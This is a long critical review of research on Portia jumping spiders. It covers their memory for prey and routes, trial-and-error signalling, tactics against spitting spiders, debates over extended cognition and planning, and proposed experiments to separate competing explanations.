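Cross and colleagues report that the longest interval between a spider's view from the first tower and its view from the second was 21 minutes, but the prey may have been visible for part of that time. The experimenters removed the scene only when the spider reached the foot of the second tower, and Earl (2023), in *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, puts the time out of view at about a minute. Any spiders that looked back from the walkway could have refreshed their memory. The experiment therefore shows that the memory lasts through a short climb, and perhaps much longer. Comparing fast and slow walkers might show whether it fades.

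### Kind, number and place

Together with the route experiments, these results suggest that *P. africana* can retain information about what the prey is and how many there are, as well as where to go to reach it. In the 2019 detour test by Cross and Jackson, the spiders that ignored the walkway after seeing leaves could have lost interest while they were still on the tower and remembered nothing about the leaves. The shutter and number experiments are better evidence of memory for the prey, because the spider had to compare a later scene with an earlier one. (Whether this memory also serves as a goal is a separate question, since an animal can recognise a change without having pictured the outcome it wanted.)

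Adult females remembered the kind of prey for 90 seconds while standing still, and juveniles remembered the number of prey during a walk, but no single spider had to do both. *Portia* may be able to remember kind, number and place at once, or it may keep only what the current task requires.

The same researchers ran both experiments and inferred memory from spiders not attacking, so a repeat by another laboratory would be valuable. Later papers by Gatto and colleagues and by Earl review the work without adding new tests. Gatto and colleagues list the number study among those that carefully controlled for cues such as area, which is a useful outside opinion of its design. Their account of the shutter experiment is less reliable. They write that spiders looked longer at changed prey before approaching it, but Cross and Jackson found no difference in delay, only in how many spiders leapt.

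Cross and Jackson told Milne in the interview that they next wanted to find out whether *Portia* can track the number of prey and the number of rivals at the same time. To do this, a spider would have to remember which number belonged to which kind of animal, which neither of the earlier experiments required.

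## Choosing among ways of attacking prey

A *Portia* that remembers what its prey is and where to find it still has to choose how to attack. It can pluck the silk or keep still, walk into the web or go round it, and move at once or wait. Jackson and Pollard (1996), in *Predatory Behavior of Jumping Spiders*, count trial and error, detours and strategies that depend on circumstances as forms of behavioural flexibility. These make very different demands on the spider. An inherited response to a particular prey requires neither learning nor foresight, while trial and error requires the spider to respond to feedback. The spider would be planning only if it chose a tactic in advance, based on the likely results.

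### An inherited way to approach spitting spiders

At Los Baños, a lowland rainforest on the Philippine island of Luzon, *Portia* often meets *Scytodes pallidus*, a spitting spider that specialises in eating jumping spiders. Spitting spiders can hit a target up to 10 body lengths away, and no other prey of *Portia* can attack from that far away. Much of the research compares the Los Baños *Portia* with those from Sagada, a high-altitude pine forest on the same island, where *S. pallidus* does not occur. The original papers call both populations *P. labiata*, but Cross and colleagues now call them *P. occidentalis*.

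*Predator–Prey Interactions Between Aggressive-Mimic Jumping Spiders (Salticidae) and Araneophagic Spitting Spiders* (Jackson, Li, Fijn and colleagues, 1998) compared how three species of *Portia*, including three populations of *P. labiata*, hunt spitting spiders. Only the Los Baños population consistently plucked the silk softly with their palps, made a detour and then leapt. They caught more spitting spiders than the others did and were better at avoiding the spit.

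The soft plucking makes a spitting spider walk about as if exploring, which keeps it out in the open. Los Baños *Portia* avoid making signals that can provoke a full attack. The detour then brings *Portia* up behind the spitting spider, which spits from its front end.

These *Portia* grew up in the laboratory and had never met a spitting spider, so they cannot have learned the sequence from experience with this prey. The sequence doesn't require foresight either, because natural selection could have linked the sight of a spitting spider to soft plucking and a detour without *Portia* anticipating what a stronger signal would do. Trial and error would be a poor way to discover the sequence, since a *Portia* that provokes a spitting spider may not live to try a different signal. An animal could avoid such fatal mistakes either by testing its actions internally or by inheriting the behavior of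 ancestors that survived.

### Signalling by trial and error

*Portia*'s inherited tactics cannot work in every web. Most web-building spiders have poor eyesight and rely on the tension and movement of their silk, which Wilcox and Jackson compare to a language. How a resident spider responds to a particular vibration depends on its species, sex, age, hunger and past experience. *Portia* hunts residents from about a tenth of its size to twice its size, so a single signal would often fail.

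*Portia* can make an enormous variety of signals. It can move each of its eight legs and two palps independently, and it can vary the speed, size and timing of every movement. It finds a signal that works by going round a loop:

1. Make a signal and watch what the resident does.
2. If the resident responds usefully, for example by coming closer without charging, repeat the signal.
3. If it does not, change the signal and go back to step 1.

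Biologists call this a generate-and-test algorithm. It needs very little memory, because the spider only has to keep using a signal while it works and try something else when it fails.

Remembering which signals had failed would help *Portia* very little if it has a huge repertoire and many of the signals work. Suppose it can make $N$ different signals and $K$ of them would work on this resident. Picking at random takes $N/K$ attempts on average, while picking at random without repeating a failure takes $(N+1)/(K+1)$. With 1,000 signals of which 100 work, remembering the failures cuts the average only from 10 attempts to 9.9. With 10 signals of which one works, it cuts the average from 10 to 5.5.

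Watching hunts cannot by itself show that *Portia* derives its signals by trial and error, because a spider that settles on one signal may have an inherited preference for using it on that prey, regardless of how the resident responds. In *Spider Flexibly Chooses Aggressive Mimicry Signals for Different Prey*, Jackson and Wilcox (1993) therefore rewarded signals chosen at random. Because the choice was random, an inherited preference would not explain a tendency to repeat whichever signal was rewarded. From these experiments and their observations of hunts, Jackson and Wilcox conclude that *Portia* uses trial and error. Jackson and Nelson's *Reliance on trial and error signal derivation by Portia africana* later added evidence for *P. africana* to the existing evidence for *P. fimbriata*, *P. labiata* and *P. schultzi*.

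This is learning in a minimal sense, because the consequences of one signal affect the next signal. Learning in a fuller sense would mean that *Portia* began its next hunt with the signal that had worked in the last one. Neither kind of learning needs foresight, since the spider finds out what a signal does by making it.

*Extended spider cognition*, a review, describes how spider-eating jumping spiders also adjust their signals to the size of the resident spider. Their signals bring a small orb-weaver rushing in. With a larger, more dangerous one, they use different signals, which draw it to the edge of the web without provoking a full attack. The review treats this adjustment as learned. But if a spider made the safer signals from the start, before the resident had responded, it would have to be going by the resident's size rather than by feedback. Even that would not show that it foresaw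 an attack, since an inherited rule linking size to type of signal would be enough to explain the choice.

### Leap or swim

In *Trial-and-Error Solving of a Confinement Problem by a Jumping Spider, Portia fimbriata*, Jackson, Carter and Tarsitano (2001) tested whether *Portia* can use trial and error for more than web signals. They gave it an escape problem unrelated to hunting, much as Edward Thorndike had done with other animals in the 1890s. They put each spider on an island in a tray of water. An atoll surrounded the island, with more water between the atoll and the edge of the tray. The spider could leap about halfway to the atoll and swim the rest, or step into the water and swim all the way.

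The experimenters decided at random whether leaping or swimming would succeed. If the spider chose the successful method, they made waves behind it with a small plastic scoop to help it across to the atoll. If it chose the other, they used waves to force it back to the island. Spiders that had reached the atoll usually used the same method again to get to the edge of the tray, and spiders back on the island usually switched to the other method.

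The spiders' choice to repeat or switch methods depended on whether the first had worked. Neither a fixed preference for leaping nor a fresh choice each time would explain this, because either would make a spider as likely to repeat its first method after failure as after success. Because success was random, the result also cannot be due to one method being better suited to water.

The spiders may have repeated a method that worked and switched after one that failed, which would require them to remember the method they had just used. An even simpler tendency, to try something different in a familiar place, could explain the switching, because failure always returned the spider to the place it had just left. Carrying some spiders back to the island after a success would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the problem requires a response to feedback rather than foresight, since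 the spider could not have known in advance from the water which method the experimenters had chosen.

*Geographic Variation in a Spider's Ability to Solve a Confinement Problem* compares the two Philippine populations. Earlier work had found that the Los Baños spiders relied more on trial and error for their web signals than the Sagada spiders. In this study, the Los Baños spiders also solved the escape problem significantly more often, after both successes and failures. In a second experiment, the first choice always failed and the spiders had repeated chances to respond. The Sagada spiders still made little use of trial and error, so their poor results in the first experiment were not just due to having too few attempts.

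Cross and colleagues describe a later test of nine species from *Portia*'s subfamily. Seven (*P. africana*, *P. schultzi*, two species of *Brettus* and three of *Cyrba*) signal in webs and derive their signals by trial and error. All seven tended to repeat successful choices and change unsuccessful ones. The other two, *Cocalus gibbosus* and *Paracyrba wanlessi*, are not known to signal, and the researchers found no evidence that they solved the problem. *Paracyrba* specialises in mosquitoes, but *Cocalus* eats spiders, so its result suggests that eating spiders does not by itself bring this ability.

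Cross and colleagues think skill at the escape problem may be a by-product of skill at signalling. The pattern fits this view, but it rests on fewer independent cases than species. The seven signalling species belong to only three genera, and they may share both abilities because a common ancestor had them.

The two Philippine populations also provide only one comparison. Los Baños has a much wider range of prey spiders, but the two sites also differ in altitude, vegetation and no doubt much else. *Portia* needs shade, and treeless rice fields cover much of the land between the sites, so the populations are probably isolated and could have diverged for reasons unrelated to prey. Studying more populations with different prey would test the idea better than studying more spiders from these two.

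### Leaping at a spitting spider or going round

Cross and colleagues include the risk of attack among the things that *Portia* can take into account when it plans a detour. The experiment they cite depends on the fact that a female *S. pallidus* carries her eggs in her jaws, which also fire the gum, so she has to put the eggs down before she can spit.

The researchers first checked that carrying eggs makes a female spitting spider less dangerous. They made small jumping spiders of another species sluggish with carbon dioxide and placed them in the spitting spiders' webs. Of 20 females without eggs, 75% spat, compared with 3% of 30 females with eggs. The researchers then caged individual Los Baños *Portia* with a spitting spider for 24 hours. Females without eggs killed 14 of 60 *Portia*, and females with eggs killed none.

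In preliminary trials, *Portia*'s signals did not seem to depend on whether the female spitting spider it was hunting had eggs, so the researchers mainly tested which route it took. They clipped a leaf to a stand, with the leaf's lower end 50 millimetres above a table and a spitting spider in a web on its underside. From a dish directly below, a *Portia* could leap onto the leaf, or it could walk to the foot of the stand, 300 millimetres away, and climb round to the leaf. Each *Portia* was tested on two consecutive days, once with an egg-carrying female and once with an eggless one, in random order.

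| Route to eggless female | Route to egg-carrying female | Los Baños | Sagada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Leap | 10 | 5 |
| Leap | Detour | 1 | 4 |
| Detour | Detour | 14 | 6 |
| Leap | Leap | 2 | 7 |

Of the 11 Los Baños spiders that changed routes, 10 went round to the eggless female and leapt at the egg-carrying one ($P = 0.007$). The Sagada spiders had no significant tendency either way. (The published test statistic for Sagada is 1.80, whereas these counts give 0.11, but neither value is significant.)

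This does not show that the two populations respond differently to eggs. If we compare the changes directly, 10 to 1 against 5 to 4, the difference could easily be chance ($P \approx 0.13$). The best-supported difference is that Los Baños spiders avoid leaping at eggless females, which are ready to spit. Only 3 of 27 Los Baños spiders leapt at one, compared with 11 of 22 Sagada spiders ($P \approx 0.004$). For egg-carrying females, the figures were 12 of 27 and 12 of 22.

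The researchers concede that spiders from different habitats may react differently to laboratory conditions. They also discuss whether the 15 Los Baños spiders that took detours to reach egg-carrying females, and the 3 that leapt at eggless ones, had misjudged the situation. They suggest that hard-to-predict behaviour may fit the everyday idea of an animal making up its own mind.

A simple rule with some randomness in it would produce the same mixture of behaviour as complicated deliberation. Suppose each Los Baños spider had an 89% chance of going round to an eggless female and a 56% chance of going round to an egg-carrying one, independently each time. Among 27 spiders, we would expect about 11, 2, 13 and 1 in the four rows of the table, close to the actual 10, 1, 14 and 2.

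The Los Baños spiders took much longer when they were cautious. Those that changed routes between tests took a median of 40 minutes to reach the web by the detour and 3 minutes by leaping. The 14 that took the detour both times were also slower when the female had no eggs, with a median of 57 minutes compared with 31 when she had eggs.

In the test with a causeway and a walkway, most of the spiders that chose a path took the detour only when the direct path was missing. Here the direct path was always open, yet 24 of 27 Los Baños spiders turned away from an eggless female they could have reached with one leap. This is better evidence that *Portia* can hold back from prey than the earlier route experiments provided, since the prey in those was out of reach.

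This behaviour is weaker evidence of planning because the prey stayed in view. The spider could look again as it walked, so it did not have to remember the prey or choose a complete route before setting off. It also did not have to learn anything about spitting spiders, since neither it nor its laboratory-reared parents had ever met one. An inherited tendency to leap only when the female's jaws are full would produce the same result, even if the spider did not anticipate being spat at.

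It is also unclear what the spiders were responding to. Egg-carrying females are safer to attack, and also easier to kill. In the cage test, *Portia* killed 54 of 60 of them but only 28 of 60 eggless females, so *Portia* may leap because it has a better chance of a meal. The egg-carrying females may also have been smaller, because the researchers matched each *Portia* to the female's length including her egg sac. Lures made from females of the same size, with and without eggs, would show whether *Portia* responds to the eggs or to the female's behavior.

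### Moving while the web shakes

The *Portia* on the rock face moved faster and farther whenever a breeze ruffled the web. Wilcox and Jackson (1998), in *Cognitive Abilities of Araneophagic Jumping Spiders*, call this a smokescreen tactic. *Portia* also moved more in experiments when wind shook the web.

*Portia* could walk when the silk moves and pause when the silk is still, without knowing that the shaking hides it. This habit requires no learning, and it requires no foresight because the wind is already blowing when the spider responds. *Portia* would show foresight only if it anticipated gusts, or refused to start a long crossing because the wind was likely to drop before the spider finished.

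A habit this simple should appear in any shaking web, including an empty one or one that holds only a trapped insect. If *Portia* behaves this way only when there is a resident spider to deceive, its response must depend on the prey as well as the wind. The response would then be more like the tactic used against spitting spiders, but it would still be a response to what is happening at the time.

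### From flexible hunting to complex cognition

*P. fimbriata* takes advantage of another kind of distraction when it hunts *Zosis genicularis*, a larger web-building spider. It waits until the *Zosis* is wrapping an insect in silk, then moves across the web to attack. A *Zosis* responds less to touch and to movements in the web while it is wrapping. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, by Irina Mikhalevich, Russell Powell and Corina Logan, uses this hunt as a test case for its argument about how to interpret flexible behaviour.

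*Portia* may respond to the wrapping movements as a simple cue to start walking. Or it may keep track of what the *Zosis* is attending to, which would also let it predict when the wrapping will end and exploit other distractions. By convention, researchers accept the simple explanation until they can rule it out. Mikhalevich and colleagues object that this standard is impossible to meet, because someone can nearly always think of a simple explanation that the data do not exclude. They also doubt that evolution generally favours simple mechanisms.

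Mikhalevich and colleagues look for a combination of flexible behaviour, surroundings with a lot of varied information relevant to survival, and enlarged brain structures for processing it, rather than starting from the simplest hypothesis. These features have evolved together in distantly related animals. Octopuses and cuttlefish, for example, hunt scattered, mobile prey and have a brain lobe for learning and memory. The nautilus, which scavenges, lacks this lobe and has poor long-term memory. *Portia* also hunts scattered and varied prey, and jumping spiders and wolf spiders have the largest supraesophageal ganglia (the part of the brain where learning and memory take place) of any arachnids. Mikhalevich and colleagues would therefore start from the hypothesis that *Portia* tracks attention, and leave it to supporters of the simple cue to show otherwise.

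They are right that the burden of proof should depend on the evidence, but this evidence is not enough to support a claim about attention. By their own account, the model supports only the claim that some complex mechanism is present, not that it is any particular one. *Portia* might choose between routes in a complex way and still use a simple cue to hunt *Zosis*.

Cross and colleagues call a behaviour flexible only if experience can change the rules that govern it. This creates another problem for inferring complex cognition from flexibility, because the tactics that best fit the definition are among those that least need complex cognition to explain them. The tactics for spitting spiders have not met the definition, because spiders with no experience of that prey used them. Signalling and the escape problem come much closer, but they only require the spider to repeat what works and change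 what fails, and Cross and colleagues point out that flexible problem solving need not be cognitive in any substantial way.

The test proposed by Mikhalevich and colleagues would not distinguish attention tracking from following a simple cue very well either. They suggest measuring whether *Portia* starts and stops walking when the *Zosis* starts and stops wrapping its prey. Close coordination would count against attention tracking, and otherwise the attention-tracking hypothesis would stand. But a *Portia* that tracked attention perfectly would also walk during the wrapping, since that is when the *Zosis* is distracted. A *Portia* that followed a simple cue might coordinate poorly because it was slow to react.

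The smokescreen results help slightly, because they show that *Portia* exploits wind as well as wrapping. It may recognise in both cases that the resident is unlikely to notice it, or it may respond to two separate cues, or even to a single one. *P. fimbriata* detects the wrapping by sight, but wrapping an insect presumably also shakes the silk, so a spider that tends to walk when the silk is moving would exploit both.

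The Philippine populations give some support to the broader model, which predicts more flexible hunting where prey are more varied. The Los Baños spiders, which have more varied prey, rely more on trial and error than the Sagada spiders. The use of feedback therefore seems to have increased with the variety of prey, but this is not evidence that the Los Baños spiders look further ahead.

A more direct test of foresight would give the *Zosis* either a small insect, which it can wrap quickly, or a large one, which takes longer, and would vary how far *Portia* has to walk. If *Portia* uses wrapping only as a cue to approach, it should set out equally readily in every case. If it looks ahead, it should start a short crossing whichever insect the *Zosis* is wrapping, but a long one only when the insect is large enough to keep the *Zosis* busy until *Portia* arrives. Varying the distance would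 separate foresight from a simple preference for approaching when the insect is large, which would appear on short crossings too.

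## What the spider could be remembering

When a *Portia* walks to the correct pole after losing sight of its prey, it must remember something it learned by looking from the tower. That could be as little as a direction to walk in, or as much as the layout of the whole route. The term "working memory" would cover anything the spider might plausibly have remembered, so using it does not narrow down the possibilities. According to Earl, psychologists first used the term for keeping a plan of action in mind, and they now apply it to sensory information as well.

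### Five explanations

At least five explanations of a correct choice are worth comparing:

- The spider fixes a direction of travel before it leaves the tower, and walks that way once it is down.
- It remembers a secondary goal, such as the foot of the right pole, and goes there.
- It keeps a running estimate of where the prey is, updating it as it walks.
- It remembers how the parts of the route connect to the prey, for example that this pole leads to that rampway, which ends at the dish.
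- It rehearses the journey internally before it leaves, and takes the path that worked in the rehearsal.

Rehearsal is a way of choosing, whereas the other four are things the spider might remember afterwards. A spider on the tower could rehearse the entire journey and then remember only which pole to go to. It would also need a record of the connections while it rehearsed.

The table compares the explanations with five findings from the earlier experiments. "Partly" means that the explanation needs an extra assumption.

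| Finding | Fixed direction | Remembered pole | Estimate of prey's position | Record of connections | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the wrong pole | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Walking away from the prey | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quitting at the top of the wrong pole | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Only if the spider remembers the route |
| Taking the causeway when present | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
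| Responding to a changed number of prey | No | No | No | No | No |

The spider cannot follow a fixed direction just by continuing to face that way, because its body points at the ground while it climbs down the side of the tower. It needs an external reference. Tarsitano and Jackson surrounded their apparatus with a white cardboard blind, but a lamp behind the observer's head lit it from one side, and the spider could have used that light as its reference.

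A fixed direction would also have to be very accurate. If the pole is 30 centimetres from the tower, an error of 10 degrees makes the spider miss it by about 5 centimetres, so the spider would have to steer the last part by sight. But a spider that steers towards the first pole it sees would often end up at the wrong one when the correct route begins farther on. A fixed direction therefore explains the behaviour of the spiders that passed the wrong pole only if they also ignored that pole when steering by sight.

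If the spider remembers the pole it needs, the first two findings are easy to explain. The two poles looked much alike, so the spider would probably have to remember the right one by its position, either in the room or relative to the tower and the other pole. The spiders that quit at the top of the wrong pole are harder to explain this way. Perhaps the view from 15 centimetres up was enough like the view from the tower for them to notice that they wanted the other pole.

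An estimate of the prey's position cannot by itself explain the choice of pole, because it does not include a route to the prey. It could explain why spiders quit, if those at the top of the pole compared the rampway's direction with the prey's estimated direction. In that case they should have quit there more often in some layouts than in others. Tarsitano and Jackson found no evidence that the giving-up points differed between their 12 set-ups, but each set-up had too few spiders for this to be strong evidence against such a comparison.

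The quitting is easiest to explain if the spider remembered how the route fitted together, because it could then tell that the rampway in front of it went the wrong way. It might not have needed to remember much, since knowing which way the first rampway ran would be enough.

The causeway result does not distinguish between the explanations, since a spider with any of these memories could take a dry path straight towards its prey.

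The response to a changed number of prey does not help choose among the five explanations either. None of them predicts it, because it depends on remembering the prey, not the route. The spider is probably not responding by tracking each prey animal's position and noticing an empty place, since rearranging the prey had no detectable effect.

Only three of the five findings are evidence about what the spider remembers of the route. Walking away from the prey and passing the wrong pole are both evidence against the idea that the spider knows only where its prey is. Quitting at the top of the wrong pole suggests that it remembers something about the route beyond the pole, though a spider that remembered both the pole and the prey's position might do the same. Hill's *Phidippus* seemed to use that combination, so it is plausible for a jumping spider.

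The three informative findings are from adult *P. fimbriata*, but the causeway and number results are from young *P. africana*, so an explanation that fits the whole table might not be true of any individual spider.

### A plan that ends at the first pole

Cross and colleagues concede that *Portia*'s plan did not have to include "every twist and turn" of the correct path. In their view, the spider's main navigational decision was to reach the start of that path.

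In the 1997 apparatus, a spider on one of the rods passed five bends but no junctions before it reached the dish. At each bend it could go on, turn back or jump off. Since there were only two poles to choose from, every spider that reached the prey could have done so by remembering only which pole to take.

This limits what we can infer from a high success rate. A spider that remembered the whole route and one that remembered only the pole would both score 94% if they made the same mistakes on the tower. Longer walkways with more bends would not distinguish them either if the walkways had no branches.

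The concession does not make the choice on the tower any simpler. To pick the right pole, the spider had to use information about the far end of the route in some way, though it could then discard that information. The experiments with two paths are much better evidence about how much a spider works out before it leaves than about how much it remembers afterward.

Cross draws a stronger conclusion in her short 2024 essay *Comparative Cognition*. She writes that *Portia* needs to hold a representation of the prey in working memory to reach it, because the prey is hidden for much of the detour. This does not follow if the spider only has to remember where the path starts. It could forget the prey at the foot of the tower, walk to the pole, follow the path to its end, and attack whatever it found there.

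The number experiment better supports Cross's claim, because those spiders did remember something about the prey while they walked. But the memory affected whether they crossed the final ramp, and it may not have helped them find their way.

In the field, remembering the starting point would often not be enough. Cross and colleagues note that *Portia*'s natural detours often have several branches and require the spider to choose a direction repeatedly. If a path has three forks with two arms each, a spider that remembers only where to start and then guesses at each fork will succeed, on average, once in eight attempts.

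A spider could handle forks by remembering the correct turn at each one. Or it could work in stages, as *Phidippus* does, facing the prey's expected position before it picks each new part of the plant to head for. It would then need to remember only one stage of the route at a time, but it would have to keep track of the prey's position throughout.

An estimate of the prey's position is harder to keep track of than a pole, because the spider has to update it with every step. Cross and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to do path integration without the equivalent of adding vectors. The only evidence they cite of path integration in salticids comes from the pursuit of prey. The experiments on salticids returning home found that the spiders used landmarks.

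So the simplest explanation of what the spider does on a laboratory rod may not explain what it does in a forest. *Portia* evolved in vegetation, and a spider that evolved to keep track of its prey through a series of forks might also do so on a bent rod, where it doesn't need to. Cross and colleagues say that researchers have not reproduced these more complex settings with *Portia*.

### Leaving some of the work to the surroundings

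If an unbranched walkway guides the spider to its prey, the spider does not have to remember the way. Hilton Japyassú and Kevin Laland take this idea much further in *Extended spider cognition*, which contrasts two views of how an animal copes with a complicated world. On the "central" view, the animal's brain contains a model of the world and works with that model. On the "extended" view, some of the work takes place in the body or the nearby surroundings, so the brain has less to store.

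They expect to find extended cognition in small predators that eat many kinds of prey, because such animals must handle a lot of information and brain tissue uses a larger share of their energy than it does in large animals.

Japyassú and Laland use a test called mutual manipulability to answer the obvious objection that almost anything an animal uses could then count as part of its mind. Under this test, an outside object is part of a cognitive system only if changing the object changes the animal's cognitive state and vice versa.

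They argue that a spider's web passes this test. When experimenters tightened the threads leading to one area of a web, the spider responded faster to vibrations from that area. Hungry spiders tighten the threads themselves, and then respond even to fruit flies, which they would usually ignore. Spiders that received prey only on the horizontal threads learned to pull those threads harder. The tension of the silk therefore affects which prey the spider notices, and the spider adjusts the tension to suit its needs.

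Web building is a second case. An orb-weaver places each new thread partly by feeling for those already laid, so the unfinished web guides the rest of the building. Damage to a particular part of the spider's brain changes the shape of its web, as do drugs such as caffeine and amphetamine.

The same test excludes prey, because putting a different insect in the web changes the spider's behavior, but changing the spider's brain does not change the supply of insects.

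By Japyassú and Laland's own standard, a laboratory walkway is not part of *Portia*'s cognitive system either, for the same reason. Cutting a gap in the walkway changes which route the spider takes, as Tarsitano and Andrew found, but nothing that happens inside the spider changes the walkway. Japyassú and Laland don't claim otherwise in their passage on route planning, which attributes *Portia*'s detours to working memory and an ability to sort prey into types.

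The best candidate for extended cognition on a detour is the spider's silk. *Portia* trails a line as it walks, and in a bush the line could mark the branches the spider had already tried, so it would not have to remember them. Silk would pass the test, since the spider lays it and it then affects where the spider goes. One of the male *Phidippus* that Hill photographed during a pursuit reached out for a silk line and climbed along it to the stem.

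But silk cannot explain the choice between two poles. Tarsitano and Jackson used acetone to remove the lines left by earlier spiders, and each spider's own line ran only back to the tower, so it could not mark a pole the spider had not yet visited.

A more modest version of the idea fits the detours better. Ken Cheng's *Cognition beyond representation* (2018) reviews varieties of "situated" cognition in animals, meaning cognition that depends closely on the body and its surroundings. The surroundings can help guide behavior without being part of the mind. On this view, the spider on the rod needs to make only one choice, and the shape of the rod guides it the rest of the way. Cross and colleagues regard *Portia* as an animal that relies on internal representation, but they come close to this view when they concede that the plan can leave out the turns.

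### How far the replies succeed

Cross and Jackson replied in the last sentence of their 2019 paper on the causeway. They wrote that the evidence for planning is "out of step" with the idea that *Portia* makes up for its small brain with simple rules, as Barrett suggested, or with extended cognition that removes the need for internal representation. They cite Cheng for the last point.

The spider needs some representation, since it had to retain the result of its inspection as it went from the tower to the pole.

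However, Japyassú and Laland's argument does not depend on that claim. They describe extended approaches as needing fewer representations or none, and their account of web building includes a good deal of memory. An orb-weaver often has to walk from one part of its web to another before attaching a thread, and it must remember how far it has gone. Showing that *Portia* remembers something is therefore not enough to refute them.

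A more telling result would show that *Portia* remembers something it could have got from its surroundings, such as the bends of an unbranched walkway. The closest evidence so far comes from the spiders that quit at the top of the wrong pole. They could have followed the rod to its end, but they seem to have stopped because of something they remembered.

Cross (2024) grants that embodied and extended cognition might compensate for a small brain, but points to a growing list of tasks in which *Portia* appears to use representations. The list includes the tests with changed prey and tasks that involve search images. An animal with a search image finds one kind of prey more easily because it is looking for that prey's features. Jackson and Li reported in 2004 that spider-eating salticids can form a search image after a single encounter. Cross argues that the spider must use its brain for such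 tasks, rather than some other means such as silk.

The shutter experiment is her best example. While the shutter was down, the spider could not see or touch any trace of the first lure, so it is hard to see how extended cognition could explain the spider's behaviour when the shutter rose.

But this is memory for prey, and the dispute about detours is mainly about routes. *Portia* could store the kind of prey in its brain and still just follow the walkway to reach it. Cross's examples show that the extended view does not cover everything *Portia* does, but to find out how much of a route it remembers, experimenters would have to change the route.

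### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of the *Portia* experiments change what the spider sees before it leaves the tower, or change the prey afterwards. To find out what the spider remembers about the route, an experimenter would have to change the arrangement of the spider, the poles and the prey after the spider had finished looking. The table lists four ways to do this and what a spider with only one kind of memory should do in each case.

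| Change | Fixed direction | Remembered pole | Estimate of prey's position | Record of connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn both rods 90 degrees around the tower | Walks to where the pole was | Goes to the moved pole, if it knows the pole by its looks | Faces where the prey was | Goes to the moved pole, if it knows the pole by its looks |
| Carry the spider 10 cm sideways | Misses the pole by about 10 cm | Corrects its path by sight | Faces about 10 cm to one side of the prey | Corrects its path by sight |
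| Add a fork after the first choice | Guesses at the fork | Guesses at the fork | Takes the arm that points at the prey | Takes the arm that led to the prey |
| Move the prey to the other box while the walkways are hidden | Keeps its direction or guesses | Keeps its pole or guesses | Knows the new position but not the way | Switches to the other pole |

The experimenters would have to turn the rods without the spider seeing, perhaps by putting a sleeve around the tower while the spider climbed down. They would also need to paint the two poles differently, because otherwise they might not be able to tell a spider that followed the moved pole from one that had confused it with the other. In control trials, they would turn the rods and then turn them back.

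A spider that remembers the pole's place in the room would go to the empty spot, and so would one that follows a fixed direction. An experimenter could tell the two apart by sliding part of the floor at the foot of the tower 10 centimetres sideways with the spider on it. A spider following a fixed direction would then walk parallel to its original path, while one that remembered the pole's place could correct for the move by looking at the room.

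The slide would also test for path integration. A spider that adds up its own steps will not count the distance the floor carried it. If the prey had been 30 centimetres straight ahead, such a spider should next turn to face about 18 degrees to one side of the prey's true position. That offset is well above the error in Hill's measurements.

The fork would directly test the concession by Cross and colleagues. The arm leading to the prey should first head away from it, so that a spider that knew only the prey's position would choose wrongly. Low walls could hide the ends of the arms from a spider at the fork. If the spider then chose correctly, it would have remembered more of the route than where the route starts.

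A test with a fork would need about 120 spiders to get 40 choices, if about a third of them finished, as on the 2019 walkway without a causeway. At least 27 of the 40 choices would have to be correct for the result to be significant. A larger share of the spiders kept going on the 1997 rods, so the rods might be a better basis for the design.

Moving the prey while the walkways are hidden is the best test of whether the spider remembers connections. The spider would first see two walkways and two boxes, with prey in one box. While the spider was still on the tower, the experimenter would hide the walkways but not the boxes behind a screen, then move the prey to the other box. In half of the trials the walkways would cross, so that the pole on the right led to the box on the left. The middle parts of the walkways would stay covered after the spider came down.

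A spider that had remembered which pole led to which box could switch straight away, but one that had remembered only "go to the left pole" could not work out the new answer. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because a spider might look carefully only at the route to the prey and never learn where the other route led. The experimenters could check this by recording its scanning.

None of these tests would clearly reveal internal rehearsal. A spider that remembers which pole leads to which box could choose the right pole without imagining the walk. A spider that did rehearse the walk might take longer to leave when the hidden route was longer, since it would have more to rehearse and nothing new to look at. But Cross and Jackson allowed their spiders up to an hour on the tower, and a delay of a few seconds would be undetectable amid the normal variation between spiders.

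### What researchers have already tried

No published experiment on *Portia* appears to have moved the poles, carried the spider or added a fork in this way. The closest are Hill's rotation experiments with *Phidippus*, which tested memory for a fly's position rather than for a route.

They do show that the outcome of such a test can depend on the set-up. When Hill turned a horizontal bar under a running spider, it kept to the bar's direction and ignored the conflicting view of the room. On the artificial plant, spiders in sunlight mostly relied on their surroundings instead. Hill also surrounded the plant with a white cylinder that left only blue sky visible overhead, to test whether the spiders could use the pattern of polarised light, as some other spiders do. In 134 of 163 trials they faced the branch where the fly had been, and in only 9 did they face its true direction, so they apparently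 could not use the pattern. A single experiment with turned rods might therefore show only which cues *Portia* relies on in that room, not what it remembers in general.

Two simpler tests would need almost no new equipment. The first is to keep watching the spider after it gives up. Tarsitano and Jackson ended each trial at that point, so nobody knows where the spiders that quit at the top of the wrong pole would have gone next. If a spider goes straight to the other pole, it must still know which one is right, and its first choice was a slip. If it wanders about, it may have noticed that something is wrong without knowing what to do about it.

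The other test uses the height of the lure. Based on the lengths of the rod's segments, the lure hung about 21 centimetres above the base, which is 4 centimetres below a spider on the tower but 6 centimetres above a spider at the top of the first pole. If the lure was 30 centimetres away from both places, the spider would have to look about 8 degrees down from the tower and 11 degrees up from the pole. With the lure removed, a camera beside the pole could show whether a *Portia* that stops there and turns towards its missing prey also tilts its body upwards. A spider that did so would be using an updated estimate of the prey's position, because it had never seen the prey from below.

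## Whether Portia has goals, beliefs and desires

A *Portia* that walks to the correct pole has kept some record of what it saw from the tower, even if the record only marks a place to go. Different evidence is needed for each of three further claims: that the spider wants the prey, that it believes the pole leads to the prey, and that it climbs the pole for that reason. Cross and Jackson come close to making all three claims, without separating them, when they write that their spiders seemed to "purposefully go about the business of assessing the situation".

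### From reaching prey to wanting it

From weakest to strongest, the claims are:

- The spider's behaviour is directed at prey. It tends to end at prey, and it changes when the prey is somewhere else.
- The spider represents prey that it can no longer see.
- This representation works as a goal, so the spider picks different means of reaching the prey in different circumstances.
- The spider has a desire for the prey and a belief about the route, and the two combine to produce its action.

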